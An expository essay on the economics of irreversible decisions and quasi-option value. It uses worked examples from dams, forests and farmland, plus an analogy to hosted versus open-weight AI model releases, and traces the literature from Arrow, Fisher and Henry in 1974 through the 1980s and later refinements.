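# Irreversibility and quasi-option value as economic grounds for precaution

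## The decision problem and the rule in use before 1974

The economics of irreversible decisions studies choices that cannot be undone, or would cost too much to undo, when the people making them expect to know more later. Much of it grew out of disputes over dams, forests and wild land in the 1960s and 1970s. Economists have since applied the same reasoning to business investment, climate policy and new technologies, including artificial intelligence.

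Two decisions illustrate the problem. In the first, a government must decide whether to let a power company dam a river and flood the valley behind the dam. Engineers can estimate the value of the electricity fairly well. It is much harder to estimate the value of the valley, which anglers and hikers use and which may contain a valuable plant that nobody has studied. Once the valley is flooded, nobody can restore it. In the second, a company must decide whether to publish the parameters of an AI model it has trained, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Users would benefit immediately, but the model may also help a few of them do serious harm, and if it does, the company cannot recall the copies.

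The dam or the model brings a fairly well-known gain soon and a possible loss later. Evidence about the size of that loss will keep arriving whether or not anyone has acted.

### Averages, discounting and evidence

Cost-benefit analysis values a project's good and bad effects in money and subtracts the bad from the good. Where the effects are uncertain, the analyst multiplies each possible net benefit by its probability and adds up the results to get the *expected net benefit*. Suppose a dam has a net benefit of 10 if the valley holds nothing rare, and −20 if the valley is the last home of a valuable species. If there is a one-in-five chance that the species lives there, the expected net benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

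Effects also fall in different years. A dollar today can earn a return before next year, so analysts count next year's dollar for less. If the yearly interest rate is r, they multiply next year's dollar by the *discount factor* 1/(1 + r), and they apply the factor once for every year of delay. At 9 per cent, the factor is about 0.92, and a dollar thirty years away counts for roughly seven and a half cents. The choice of rate can affect the result as much as any engineering measurement. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, studied a plan for a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon on the Snake River. They put the dam's present value at $18.5 million with a discount rate of 8 per cent and $9.9 million with a rate of 10 per cent.

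The one-in-five chance of a rare species is a *prior belief*, a probability that someone holds before new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule turns it into a revised belief. Say that biologists survey the valley. If the species lives there, they have an 80 per cent chance of finding traces of it. If it does not, they have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking something else for a trace. The probability that the species is there, given that they report traces, is then

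(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3.

If they report nothing, the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.76, or about one in nineteen. They report traces 24 per cent of the time, and the average of the two revised beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original one in five. So nobody can say beforehand which way the survey will move the belief, but it may still change the decision a great deal. The expected net benefit of the dam falls from 4 to −10 after a report of traces and rises to about 8.4 after a report of nothing.

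### The rule, and a canyon

The general rule before 1974 was to replace every uncertain quantity with its average, discount future values, and go ahead if the total was positive. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, call this the "open-loop" approach and note that most applied studies of environmental decisions still used it decades later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes the same approach in the usual study of a forest, where the analyst compares the expected value of clearing the land with the expected value of keeping it and picks the larger.

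Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the rule a respectable defence in 1970. They argued that a government need not value an uncertain asset below its average value, as a private investor who dislikes risk would. According to Rees's summary in *A Note on the Arrow Lind Theorem*, the social cost of a public project's risk tends to zero, under certain conditions, as the population grows, and the government can then decide by expected net benefit alone. Each taxpayer's share of the risk is too small to mind. But the conditions matter for wild land. If everyone enjoys the whole of a valley at once without crowding anyone else, the risk is not divided among them, and Mäler and Fisher show that a larger population then raises its total cost.

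Hells Canyon shows how the rule worked in practice and how much its result depended on what went into the averages. Analysts traditionally valued a hydroelectric dam by the money it saved compared with the cheapest other source of the same power. By this measure, the largest proposed dam was worth $2.9 million a year. Fisher and colleagues could value only some uses of the wild canyon, mainly fishing and hunting, and these came to $895,000 in the first year, so a simple comparison favored the dam by about three to one.

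They then changed two assumptions. The traditional method fixed the technology of other power stations at the date of construction. They instead allowed for new plants replacing old ones, which would make the other stations cheaper to run and shrink the dam's advantage. This lowered the dam's gross benefits only slightly but cut its net present value by about half, because the dam and its alternatives were close in cost. They also allowed for the fast growth in demand for wilderness. With both changes and a discount rate of 9 per cent, the canyon would be worth more than the dam over the whole period if it yielded only about $80,000 in its first year, which was less than a tenth of what it already yielded. Under the least favourable combination of assumptions they published, the required figure was still below $150,000.

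The verdict in this case changed without any appeal to learning. Fisher and colleagues still worked with expected benefits along one forecast path. They modelled irreversibility as a condition that investment in development could never be negative, and concluded from this that holding back a project can be right even when its current benefits exceed its current costs, if one would want to undo it in the fairly near future and could not. This argument relies on foresight and would hold even for a planner who knew the future exactly. They also noted that a decision to leave the canyon alone could be revised if, for example, energy costs stopped falling, but they put no value on being able to revise it.

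### Now or later

The rule leaves out that value. It considers only whether to build the dam, although the government can also choose when to build it. With two periods and two uses of the land, there are three possible sequences: build now, leave the valley alone in both periods, or leave it alone now and build later. The fourth combination, building now and restoring the valley later, is impossible because the flooding can't be undone. A planner who averages over all the outcomes today will compare the first two sequences, and may even consider building on a fixed later date, but will not account for a choice that depends on what the biologists find.

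In the survey example, the dam passes the rule because 4 is more than zero. But if the government builds this year and the biologists report traces next year, the report will come too late to save the valley. If the government waits, it can build if the biologists find nothing and keep the valley if they find traces. Waiting means losing a year of electricity, and the OECD chapter adds that there is nothing to gain from delay if no information is going to come. Whether waiting is worthwhile can be calculated by comparing the lost electricity with the value of being able to act on the report, but the old rule omitted this calculation. An AI company makes the same omission if it considers only whether or not to publish a model's parameters on the launch date, when it could withhold them for some months of further testing.

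Planners of the period knew that their estimates were uncertain, and they often padded the costs, assumed a shorter life for the dam, or added a margin to the interest rate. These adjustments made building look worse, but they did not compare building now with deciding later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working independently, worked out the value that planners missed by leaving out this comparison. Arrow and Fisher named it quasi-option value.

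### How far an act can be undone

Everything above depends on the dam being permanent, but permanence is hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time runs only one way, "any loss is, in a sense, irreversible". That sense is too broad to help a planner, who needs to know whether a later decision-maker can restore the earlier position, and at what price.

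Acts fall into three grades on that test. Some can be undone for free, as when a ranger closes a footpath and can reopen it the next day. Mäler and Fisher observe that if an act can be reversed completely and at no cost, the prospect of better information need not enter the analysis, since one can act now and correct the mistake when it becomes apparent. Other acts can be undone at a cost, the *reversal cost*, which Mäler and Fisher represent as a fixed amount γ for each unit of development later removed. Setting γ at zero gives the free case. If γ is so high that nobody would ever pay it, the act belongs in the third grade, with irreversible acts.

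An act can be irreversible because undoing it is physically impossible or because it is too expensive. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, contrast the destruction of a redwood forest with the destruction of the last redwood seed. Only the second is strictly irreversible, but a forest that takes many centuries to return is gone for every practical purpose. They treat the loss of species as the one exception to their view that irreversibility is a matter of cost and time. Developed land sometimes partly recovers on its own, and Fisher and colleagues allowed for this with a yearly rate at which it reverts to the wild. They doubted that this changed much, since the land may revert far more slowly than people come to want it back. Regrowth may also fail to restore what was there before, because hardy grasses can take over the ground after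 clear-cutting and leave no room for the old trees to return.

Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) gives a more general definition, in which one position is more flexible than another if it leaves more new positions within reach for any given outlay. This definition fits the two main ways of releasing an AI model. In a *hosted release*, the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and answers users' requests from there. It can later add restrictions, replace the model or switch it off. These changes can disrupt customers who have built products on the model, and switching it off does not repair harm that has already happened. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the parameters, most of which are usually called weights. Anyone can then copy and run them, and nobody can recall them. A developer can start with a hosted release and publish the parameters later,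 but it cannot do the reverse, just as the power company cannot build the dam and then get the valley back.

How reversible a release is affects when to look for evidence of harm. *Ex-ante assurance* is evidence, gathered before release by the developer or outside examiners, that a system is safe enough. *Reacting afterwards* means releasing the system, watching for harm, and then restricting, correcting or withdrawing it. The developer of a hosted model can combine the two, testing for a while and then shutting the model down if it causes harm that the tests missed. A model with open weights stays in circulation after release, though people may still notice the harm, warn others and strengthen defences against it. Even for a hosted model, reacting afterwards works only if somebody notices the harm in time, and some harms appear slowly or happen all at once.

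### The older "option value"

A different idea with almost the same name already existed. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod asked what should happen to a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park, if the owner charged every visitor the most that visitor would pay and still lost money. By ordinary reasoning, the park should close. According to Reiling and Anderson, Weisbrod answered that many people who have not visited, and may never do so, would pay something to keep the chance of going, and that the owner has no way to charge them.

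Later writers made this idea precise by defining *option value* as the most a person would pay now to secure future access, minus the average benefit the person could expect from visiting. Option value behaves like an insurance premium, so it depends on *risk aversion*, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average. In the models of the early 1970s, a person indifferent to risk has an option value of zero. Richard Schmalensee showed in 1972 that it can be positive or negative even for people who dislike risk, because keeping the park may be the riskier course for some of them. If Arrow and Lind were right that a large public can ignore small shares of risk, a government may have little reason to count option value. Reiling and Anderson concluded that adjusting for it was either impossible or unwarranted.

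None of these objections affects the value of waiting for the biologists' report. As Graham-Tomasi notes, Arrow and Fisher derived quasi-option value for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about average outcomes. Such a person would still want to see the report before the valley is flooded.

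## 1974: Arrow, Fisher and Henry on why waiting has extra value

Arrow and Fisher worked out how much such a person should give up to see the report first. They started from a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese, whose review of pollution damage studies found that they treated chance events as certain. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher allowed for the uncertainty and found that in certain important cases it lowers the net benefits of an activity that harms the environment. In those cases, an efficient policy would generally restrict the activity somewhat.

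### Two periods and a tract of land

In the model, a planner decides now, and again later, how much of a tract of wild land to develop. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the model in notation that is easier to follow than the original. They call the share of the land developed in the first period d₁ and the further share developed in the second d₂. Neither share can be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1. Because d₂ cannot be negative, the planner can add to the developed area later but can never reduce it.

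The planner knows the first-period net benefit, B₁(d₁), which includes whatever the undeveloped land yields. The second-period benefit, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on the total area developed and on θ, something the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant in the valley contains a useful drug.

The model makes three more assumptions. First, benefits rise or fall in proportion to the area developed, so if the first hectare is worth developing, the last one is too, and the planner need only compare developing everything with developing nothing. Second, the planner wants the highest expected benefit over the two periods. This makes her neutral to risk if she measures benefits in money, but Fisher and Hanemann point out that she could measure them in units of satisfaction instead, and the argument would then cover a planner who dislikes risk. Third, the news about θ does not depend on what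 she does in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann think this suits wild land, because chemists learn about a plant's medicinal properties by studying it, not by clearing its habitat.

### The two-period example

Suppose going ahead with a project yields, in present value, 1 in the first period and then either +6 or −4 in the second, with equal chance. Leaving the land alone yields nothing in either period. A planner who waits will know by the second period which result the project would bring, and can then decide whether to start it.

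Going ahead now is worth

1 + ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1 + 3 − 2 = 2.

If the planner waits and no news arrives, she faces the same gamble one period later, without the first-period gain. The gamble is worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average, which is better than nothing, so she takes it. Waiting without learning is therefore worth 1. Going ahead now is worth 2, so under the old rule she should go ahead now.

If news does arrive, she will start the project only when it is going to yield +6, and will otherwise leave the land alone. Waiting is then worth

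½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3.

She should wait, because waiting is worth 3 on average and acting now is worth 2. By waiting she gives up a certain gain of 1 but avoids a 50% chance of losing 4, which is worth 2 on average.

### Why the old rule understates waiting

The same thing happens with any other numbers. Fisher and Hanemann write V* for the value of a first-period choice when no news will come and V̂ for its value when the planner will learn θ before the second period. E stands for the average over everything that θ might be, and max for the larger of two quantities. Leaving the land alone in the first period is then worth

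V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] } without news, and

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ] with news.

The two lines differ only in the order of the operations. Without news, the planner averages first and then picks the land use with the better average, whereas with news she picks the better use in each case before the average is taken.

Developing everything in the first period is worth the same either way:

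V*(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

The news makes no difference here because she can no longer do anything about it.

For every θ, the larger of the two second-period benefits is at least as large as either one, so its average is at least as large as the higher of their two averages. V̂(0) is therefore never less than V*(0). (Fisher and Hanemann derive this from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of curved functions.) Expecting news can raise the value of leaving the land alone but cannot change the value of developing it, so a planner who expects news will never develop more in the first period than one who expects none, and may develop less if the best use of the land depends on what she learns.

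When development has the better average in the second period, the old rule compares only first-period benefits, because V*(0) − V*(1) reduces to B₁(0) − B₁(1). The second-period benefits cancel out because a planner who expects no news will develop the land in the second period anyway. In the example, she compares 0 with 1, and would do the same if the possible loss were 5 instead of 4.

### Quasi-option value as a charge on going ahead

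Arrow and Fisher defined quasi-option value as a correction to this rule. In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a shadow tax on development, meaning a charge that nobody actually pays but that the planner enters in her calculation. The charge has to make the gap between waiting and going ahead, as the old rule measures it, equal to the true gap:

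V*(0) − [V*(1) − charge] = V̂(0) − V̂(1).

Since V*(1) and V̂(1) are equal, the charge is V̂(0) − V*(0), which in the example is 3 − 1 = 2. A planner who uses the old rule but deducts 2 from the value of going ahead will compare 0 for going ahead with 1 for waiting, and decide to wait. The difference of 1 matches the true difference, 3 − 2.

The charge is also the amount that the first-period return must exceed to justify going ahead immediately. If that return were more than 2, instead of 1, the planner should not wait.

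Fisher and Hanemann's note gives a simple formula for a project with one good and one bad possible result. If the project looks worthwhile on average, quasi-option value is the probability of the bad result multiplied by the size of the loss, here ½ × 4 = 2. The gain of 6 does not enter, because the planner would collect it whether she waited or not. If the project looks like a loss on average, quasi-option value is the probability of the good result multiplied by the gain, because she would abandon the project unless she learned that the result would be good.

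Going ahead can be the better choice even when quasi-option value is positive. Suppose the chance of the good result is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Going ahead is then worth 1 + 4.8 − 0.8 = 5, and waiting for news is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the planner should go ahead even though she cannot undo the project and will soon know more. Quasi-option value is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 she would lose by waiting. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of the good result is below 0.75.

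The economist A. Myrick Freeman confused these two quantities in 1984, when he disputed that quasi-option value must be positive. According to Fisher and Hanemann, he had calculated the net advantage of waiting, which in this case is 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, and mistaken it for quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher had written that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual, so they had not ruled out irreversible projects.

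### Henry's ring road

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry analyzed planners' decision about whether to destroy public forests to build a highway around Paris. He defined an irreversible decision as one that greatly reduces the choices open later.

Henry's result holds whether the planner will learn everything or only enough to rule out some possibilities. He described what she will know with an *information structure*, which sets out the possibilities she will be able to tell apart at each date. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible course more often than she should, even if she is risk-neutral. He called this the *irreversibility effect*, a name later economists also use for the broader claim that someone who expects better information should commit less today to an irreversible act.

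The two-period example can show the value of waiting for imperfect information. Suppose the planner who waits will see only a forecast, which is right nine times in ten. After a favourable forecast, the project is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 on average, and she starts it. After an unfavourable one, it is worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −3, and she leaves the land alone. The two forecasts are equally likely, so waiting is worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would get with certain knowledge but more than the 2 from going ahead now.

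If the forecast is right only eight times in ten, waiting and going ahead are both worth 2. With a less reliable forecast, waiting is not worth the lost first-period gain. If the forecast is right six times in ten or less, the project at least breaks even on average even after an unfavourable forecast. No forecast would then give the planner a reason to change her plans, so quasi-option value is zero.

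Graham-Tomasi, writing about tropical rainforest, concludes that the mere prospect of better research should lead to more conservation, even though the research could equally well find that the forest is worth less than people thought. As with the dam, this is because loggers who wait can still fell the forest next year, but cannot restore it once they have felled it.

### Taking away one condition at a time

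The result depends on irreversibility, uncertainty and learning, and it disappears if any of them is missing.

*Irreversibility.* Suppose the planner could undo the project for nothing as soon as the news arrived, and so avoid the loss of 4. Going ahead now would be worth 1 + ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 4, against 3 for waiting, so she should go ahead. The news is still valuable in this case, but it is equally valuable on both courses. It raises the value of going ahead from 2 to 4 and the value of waiting from 1 to 3. The old rule therefore measures the gap between them correctly, and the charge needed to correct it is zero. (If undoing the project is possible but costs something, the answer depends on the cost.)

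Waiting has extra value only if the second-period result is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the result will be +1, the average of +6 and −4. Going ahead is then worth 2, waiting is worth 1, and further study would add nothing. If everyone knows instead that the result will be −4, going ahead is worth −3, and the old rule rejects the project without any correction.

Waiting is again worth 1 if the planner learns the result only after the second decision, because the planner has lost the first-period gain and faces the same gamble as before.

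Learning helps only if it can change what the planner does. Suppose an irreversible project will yield +6 or +2 in the second period, with equal chance, and the planner will learn which by waiting. She will go ahead in the second period whatever she learns, so waiting is worth 4 with or without the news, and quasi-option value is zero. It is also zero if every possible result is a loss. Graham-Tomasi proves the same point for a model with many periods and varying rates of extraction, in which the prospect of better information leads to more caution only if the news could be either good or bad.

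Even when all its conditions hold, the proof covers only all-or-nothing choices and information that arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. Economists found in the 1980s that the effect can fail or reverse in other cases.

### What the news is worth

Quasi-option value looks like something that decision theorists already had, the *expected value of perfect information*, which is the most a person should pay to learn the truth before deciding. Jon Conrad suggested in 1980 that the two were the same. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that they are related but distinct. He defined the quantity as V̂(0) − V*(0), the gain from learning for a planner who leaves the land alone in the first period. (Hanemann, like Henry and many later writers, calls it simply "option value", although it is different from Weisbrod's option value.)

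The value of information in the whole decision is the best the planner can do with news minus the best she can do without it. In the example, her best course with news is to wait, worth 3, and her best course without it is to go ahead, worth 2, so the news is worth 1 to her. Quasi-option value is 2 because it assumes that she waits whether or not she will get news. If a law forbade development in the first period, the news would be worth 2 to her, since she would get 3 with it and only 1 without it.

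The following table gives both quantities for the two-period example with three different chances of the good result.

| Chance of +6 | Go ahead now | Wait, no news | Wait for news | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

When the chance is 0.2, the planner would wait whether or not she expected news, and quasi-option value equals the value of the news. When the chance is 0.8, she would go ahead in either case, so the news is worth nothing to her, but quasi-option value is still 0.8. Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is never less than the value of the news. The planner would never go ahead if she expected news but wait if she did not, because the prospect of news never weakens the case for waiting in this model.

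Quasi-option value can be defined as a charge on development or as the value of new information to someone who waits. The two definitions give the same number when the planner must develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions change if the planner can develop part of the land, and Graham-Tomasi notes that the two definitions can then give different answers. Graham-Tomasi prefers the charge because it is more closely tied to how much to develop now.

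### Counting it once

Freeman wrote that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it, and his critics Fisher and Hanemann agreed. If an analyst correctly calculates that waiting is worth 3, that figure already includes the benefit of acting on the news, so adding 2 for quasi-option value would count that benefit twice.

The mistake can change the decision. Suppose the project yields 2.5 in the first period instead of 1, with the same chances afterwards. Going ahead is worth 3.5 and waiting for news is worth 3, so the planner should go ahead. If she adds 2 to the value of waiting, she gets 5 and wrongly decides to wait. She should add this correction only if her study used averages and valued waiting at 1.

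Quasi-option value differs from *existence value*, the worth that people place on the survival of a species they may never see or use. Existence value is a separate benefit that an analyst must add to the value of visits and fishing, whereas quasi-option value corrects an error in how the analyst combined the benefits. Nobody can measure quasi-option value first to avoid a full analysis, because calculating the correction requires the value of waiting and then deciding with new information, and anyone who has that number no longer needs the correction.

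Fisher and Hanemann nevertheless wanted to see how large the error might be. They used the example of a wild relative of corn found in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. The plant regrows every year without replanting, and breeders hoped to pass this trait on to ordinary corn to make it cheaper to grow. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would produce any such benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion a year. For development, they assumed a 90 per cent chance of some benefit and a best case of $7 billion. The expected future benefit was $763 million for preservation and $3.111 billion for development.

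On these averages development looked about four times as valuable as preservation, yet quasi-option value came to $328 million. Developing the land immediately would be right only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that sum, whereas a planner who ignored the research would develop for any excess at all. Fisher and Hanemann called the example partly hypothetical and assumed a best case for development about as large as the one for preservation, so the figure does not describe a real project. It does show that quasi-option value can be large even when the averages clearly favour one side. As late as 1993, Graham-Tomasi could find only a few real applications.

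They also suggested getting the number by surveying the planner. The survey would ask her to assume that she does not develop the land now, and then ask what she would pay to learn about future benefits before her second decision. In the two-period example, the right answer is 2. A planner who overlooked the assumption would answer 1.

### A test with students

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether people behave as the theory says they should. Student subjects first chose a portfolio, which could leave them more or less flexibility, and then made an investment decision. Rauchs and Willinger varied how much information the subjects could expect to receive between the two choices. By Henry's account of rational behavior, subjects who expected more information should have chosen a more flexible position at the start. They did, and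 Rauchs and Willinger reported strong support for the effect.

Henry's argument assumes that people maximise expected utility, meaning they weight the satisfaction from each result by its probability. Many experiments have found that real people often do not. In a companion paper, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger therefore made no specific assumption about how their subjects made decisions. Their results again agreed with the prediction, and they concluded that the effect is also compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility.

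The experiments tested the direction of the response, but a planner also needs to know its size. In the two-period example, she should wait for a forecast that is right nine times in ten but not for one that is right seven times in ten. The students also had an advantage over users of the old rule, because they were shown the later choice and told that they would get information before making it.

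## The 1980s: when learning does not favour waiting

In the 1974 models, the planner develops all of the land or none of it, and she learns the same information whatever she decides. Many real decisions don't fit either assumption. A firm can build a large factory or a small one, and an oil company finds out what lies under the seabed by drilling into it. During the 1980s, economists studied the irreversibility effect in such cases and found that better information can sometimes be a reason to commit more today.

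### Epstein's theorem

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studied a person who makes one choice, receives some news, and then makes another. He compared decisions that start from the same beliefs and differ only in how informative the news will be. One source of news is more informative than another if nobody would do worse by using it instead, whatever their aims. For all-or-nothing choices, Epstein confirmed the 1974 result in a few lines, calling it "trivial to derive".

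When the person can choose how much to commit, the effect of better news on that choice depends on how the later worth of one more unit of commitment varies with her beliefs. News spreads beliefs out. In the survey of the valley, a one-in-five belief that the species is there becomes either two in three or one in nineteen, and a more reliable survey would push these two figures further apart without changing their average. If a graph of the unit's later worth against belief bends upwards (is convex), the average worth over the two beliefs is higher than the worth at their average. Better news then raises the average worth of committing, so she should commit more. If the curve bends downwards (is concave), better news lowers that average and she should commit less.

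In symbols, let d₁ be the amount committed today, d₂ the later choice, and p the set of probabilities that the person attaches to the possible values of θ once the news is in. The best she can then expect from the future is

J(d₁, p) = max Σ p(θ) B₂(d₁, d₂, θ),

where the sum runs over every θ and the maximum over every d₂ that d₁ still allows. Write J′ for the rate at which J changes with d₁. The theorem has three parts:

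- If J′ is concave in p, better information never raises the best d₁.
- If J′ is convex in p, better information never lowers it.
- If J′ is neither, some improvements in the news raise the best d₁ and others lower it.

(The theorem assumes that J is concave in d₁, so that each unit committed adds less than the one before, and that there is a single best choice.)

Epstein applied this to a planner who can pave over any share of a tract of farmland for highways. Each extra hectare of farm or road brings less benefit than the last. If she paves one more hectare today, she loses nothing later if the news leads her to pave at least that much. Otherwise she loses the expected net benefit of keeping that hectare as farmland. J′ is therefore the smaller of zero and a linear function of her beliefs, which makes it concave, so she should pave less today when she expects more informative news. By the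 same reasoning, a firm that can order machines now or order more later at a higher price should make a smaller first order when it expects more informative news.

### A larger factory and a smaller nest egg

The answer can change if the firm can order machines only once and can adjust only its workforce afterwards. Suppose that K machines and L workers produce K^¼ × L^½ units of output. A machine costs ½, a worker costs 1, and the price of the output will be either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Once the firm has its machines, it hires the number of workers that maximizes its expected profit. If it expects a price m, that profit, before paying for the machines, is m²√K/4.

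A firm that will learn nothing before hiring expects a price of 2. Its expected profit is √K − K/2, which is highest when K is 1. A firm that will learn the price before hiring gets √K/4 half the time and 9√K/4 the other half, an average of 1.25√K before paying for the machines. Its expected profit is 1.25√K − K/2, which is highest when K is about 1.56. It should therefore order 56 per cent more machines, although it can never sell them or send them back. Learning the price lets the firm hire nine times as many workers at the high price as at the low one, and workers produce more when they have more machines. In the theorem's terms, J′ rises with the square of the expected price, so it is convex in beliefs.

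If workers can easily do the machines' job, a firm that expects better information should order fewer machines and rely on hiring. Otherwise it should order more. For a common family of production functions, Epstein put the border between the two cases at σ = 1/(1 − μ), where σ measures how easily one input replaces the other and μ is the percentage rise in output when both inputs grow by 1 per cent. In this example σ is 1, below the border of 4, so learning favours more machines.

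Epstein also considered someone dividing her wealth among three periods. She cannot save what she has already consumed, so one might expect her to consume less at first if she will soon learn the return on her savings. Suppose she has 100 and gives the three periods equal weight. Money saved in the first period keeps its value until the second, and money saved in the second is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter by the third.

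Her decision depends on her *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to her as she consumes more. If it is 2, she consumes 28.9 in the first period if she will learn nothing, and 29.7 if she will learn the return before the second period. If it is ½, she consumes 28.1 and 26.2 respectively. Learning the return gives her a reason to save more, because she will be able to use her wealth better. But she will also need less wealth to live equally well later, which is a reason to consume more now. The two effects cancel when relative risk aversion is 1, and the second is stronger above 1.

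### How widely does the effect hold?

In *On the Irreversibility Effect*, Freixas and Laffont (1984) studied problems with *separable* benefits, in which today's choice affects later benefits only by limiting later choices. They showed that the irreversibility effect holds if the planner's total expected benefit has a single peak as preservation increases. They also constructed an example with more than one peak, in which the effect fails because the planner who expects no news has the stronger reason to preserve. In one possible state of the world, the later benefit of using the resource rises, falls, and rises again to the same height. A planner who knows she is in that state can stop at the first peak and does not need a stock large enough to reach the second. A planner without news must pick one amount for every state, and the larger stock helps her in all of them.

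Two decades later, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), some of whom had helped develop quasi-option value, argued in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the literature had made such failures look too common. They slightly changed one benefit function in this example, and the effect returned even though the total still had more than one peak. A single peak is therefore sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They added that most plausible benefit functions have a single peak anyway.

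They also disputed that the factory is a counterexample. They argued that because the firm can neither buy nor sell machines later, having fewer machines does not necessarily make it more flexible. They measured flexibility by the range of output the firm could produce, and proved that learning always moves the firm towards the wider range. In the example above, having 1.56 machines instead of 1 raises the output of any given workforce by about 12 per cent and widens the range in the same proportion.

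This preserves the effect by changing what it means. Using it to argue for sinking less money into machines will still give the wrong answer. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, doubt that "flexible" is the right word for the choices that learning favours, because they found that in such models these choices increase the loss from later mistakes. A firm with more machines loses more by hiring the wrong number of workers, but it can accept this if it expects to know the price when it hires.

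Narain and colleagues accepted that the irreversibility effect fails in the savings example. The usual formula uses one number both for a person's dislike of risk and for her wish to keep consumption even over time, so they ran simulations that separated the two. Learning reduced saving only when the person was unwilling to shift consumption between periods, and it could do so whether her aversion to risk was high or low. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2007) kept this exception in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*. It does not arise in an ordinary cost-benefit study, which adds up discounted benefits and so treats a gain in one period as a full substitute for a loss in another.

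Salanié and Treich confirmed that the effect always holds when benefits are separable and the act is strictly irreversible, but their results outside the 1974 setting were less reassuring. A strict constraint treats undoing the act as infinitely expensive. When they replaced it with costs that rise smoothly as the planner changes course, the direction of the effect usually became uncertain. In a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest with such costs, the direction depended on how the curvature of the cost function changes, which few planners could estimate. Results were similarly ambiguous in studies of greenhouse gas emissions.

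A flooded valley comes close to the strict case, so these results do not weaken the argument for the biologists' survey. They matter more for decisions that are costly to adjust but not final.

### Facts that come only from going ahead

Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, independently questioned where the news comes from. The 1974 planner engages in *learning by waiting*: the information arrives with time or from research, whether or not she develops the land. Miller and Lad and Freeman considered *learning by doing*, in which the information arrives only because somebody has gone ahead. (Economists have since carried this distinction into models of AI adoption.)

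Learning by doing can reverse the advice in the two-period example, where going ahead gives 1 now and then either +6 or −4. If nobody can find out which it will be without starting the project, waiting is worth 1 and going ahead is worth 2, so the planner should go ahead.

She may do better by starting with a small trial. Suppose she can start with 1 per cent of the project, that this reveals how the rest would turn out, and that gains and losses are proportional to size. The trial is worth 1 per cent of 2, or 0.02. The remaining 99 per cent is worth 99 per cent of 3, or 2.97, because she will start it only if the trial goes well. The total of 2.99 is more than the value of either waiting or going ahead in full, and would still be more if running the trial cost an extra 0.9.

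Freeman assumed that any development, however little, reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, thought this assumption too strong. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether logging will wipe out a species, and a deeper well has a better chance of showing whether there is oil. In their model, the chance of learning the answer rises with the share developed.

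The table below applies three assumptions about learning to the two-period example. In the last column, the chance of learning the answer equals the share of the project developed, so developing half gives a 50% chance. If the planner learns nothing, she starts the rest in the second period based on the average odds.

| Share developed now | News arrives anyway | Any development reveals the answer | Chance of learning equals share developed |
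|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.03 |
| 75 per cent | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best choice is to wait in the first case, run a tiny trial in the second, and develop three quarters of the land in the third. That last development is too large to be much of a trial, and it gains only about 0.13 over developing all the land.

Attanasi and Montesano also found that testing can be worth more when news may arrive by itself. Suppose the third case also had an even chance that the answer would come out without a test. If the planner cannot test, waiting and going ahead are both worth 2. If she can, she should develop half of the land, which is worth 2.25. The option to test then adds 0.25, compared with 0.13 when there is no outside news, and she develops less. If the chance of outside news rises to three quarters, she should develop nothing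 and wait.

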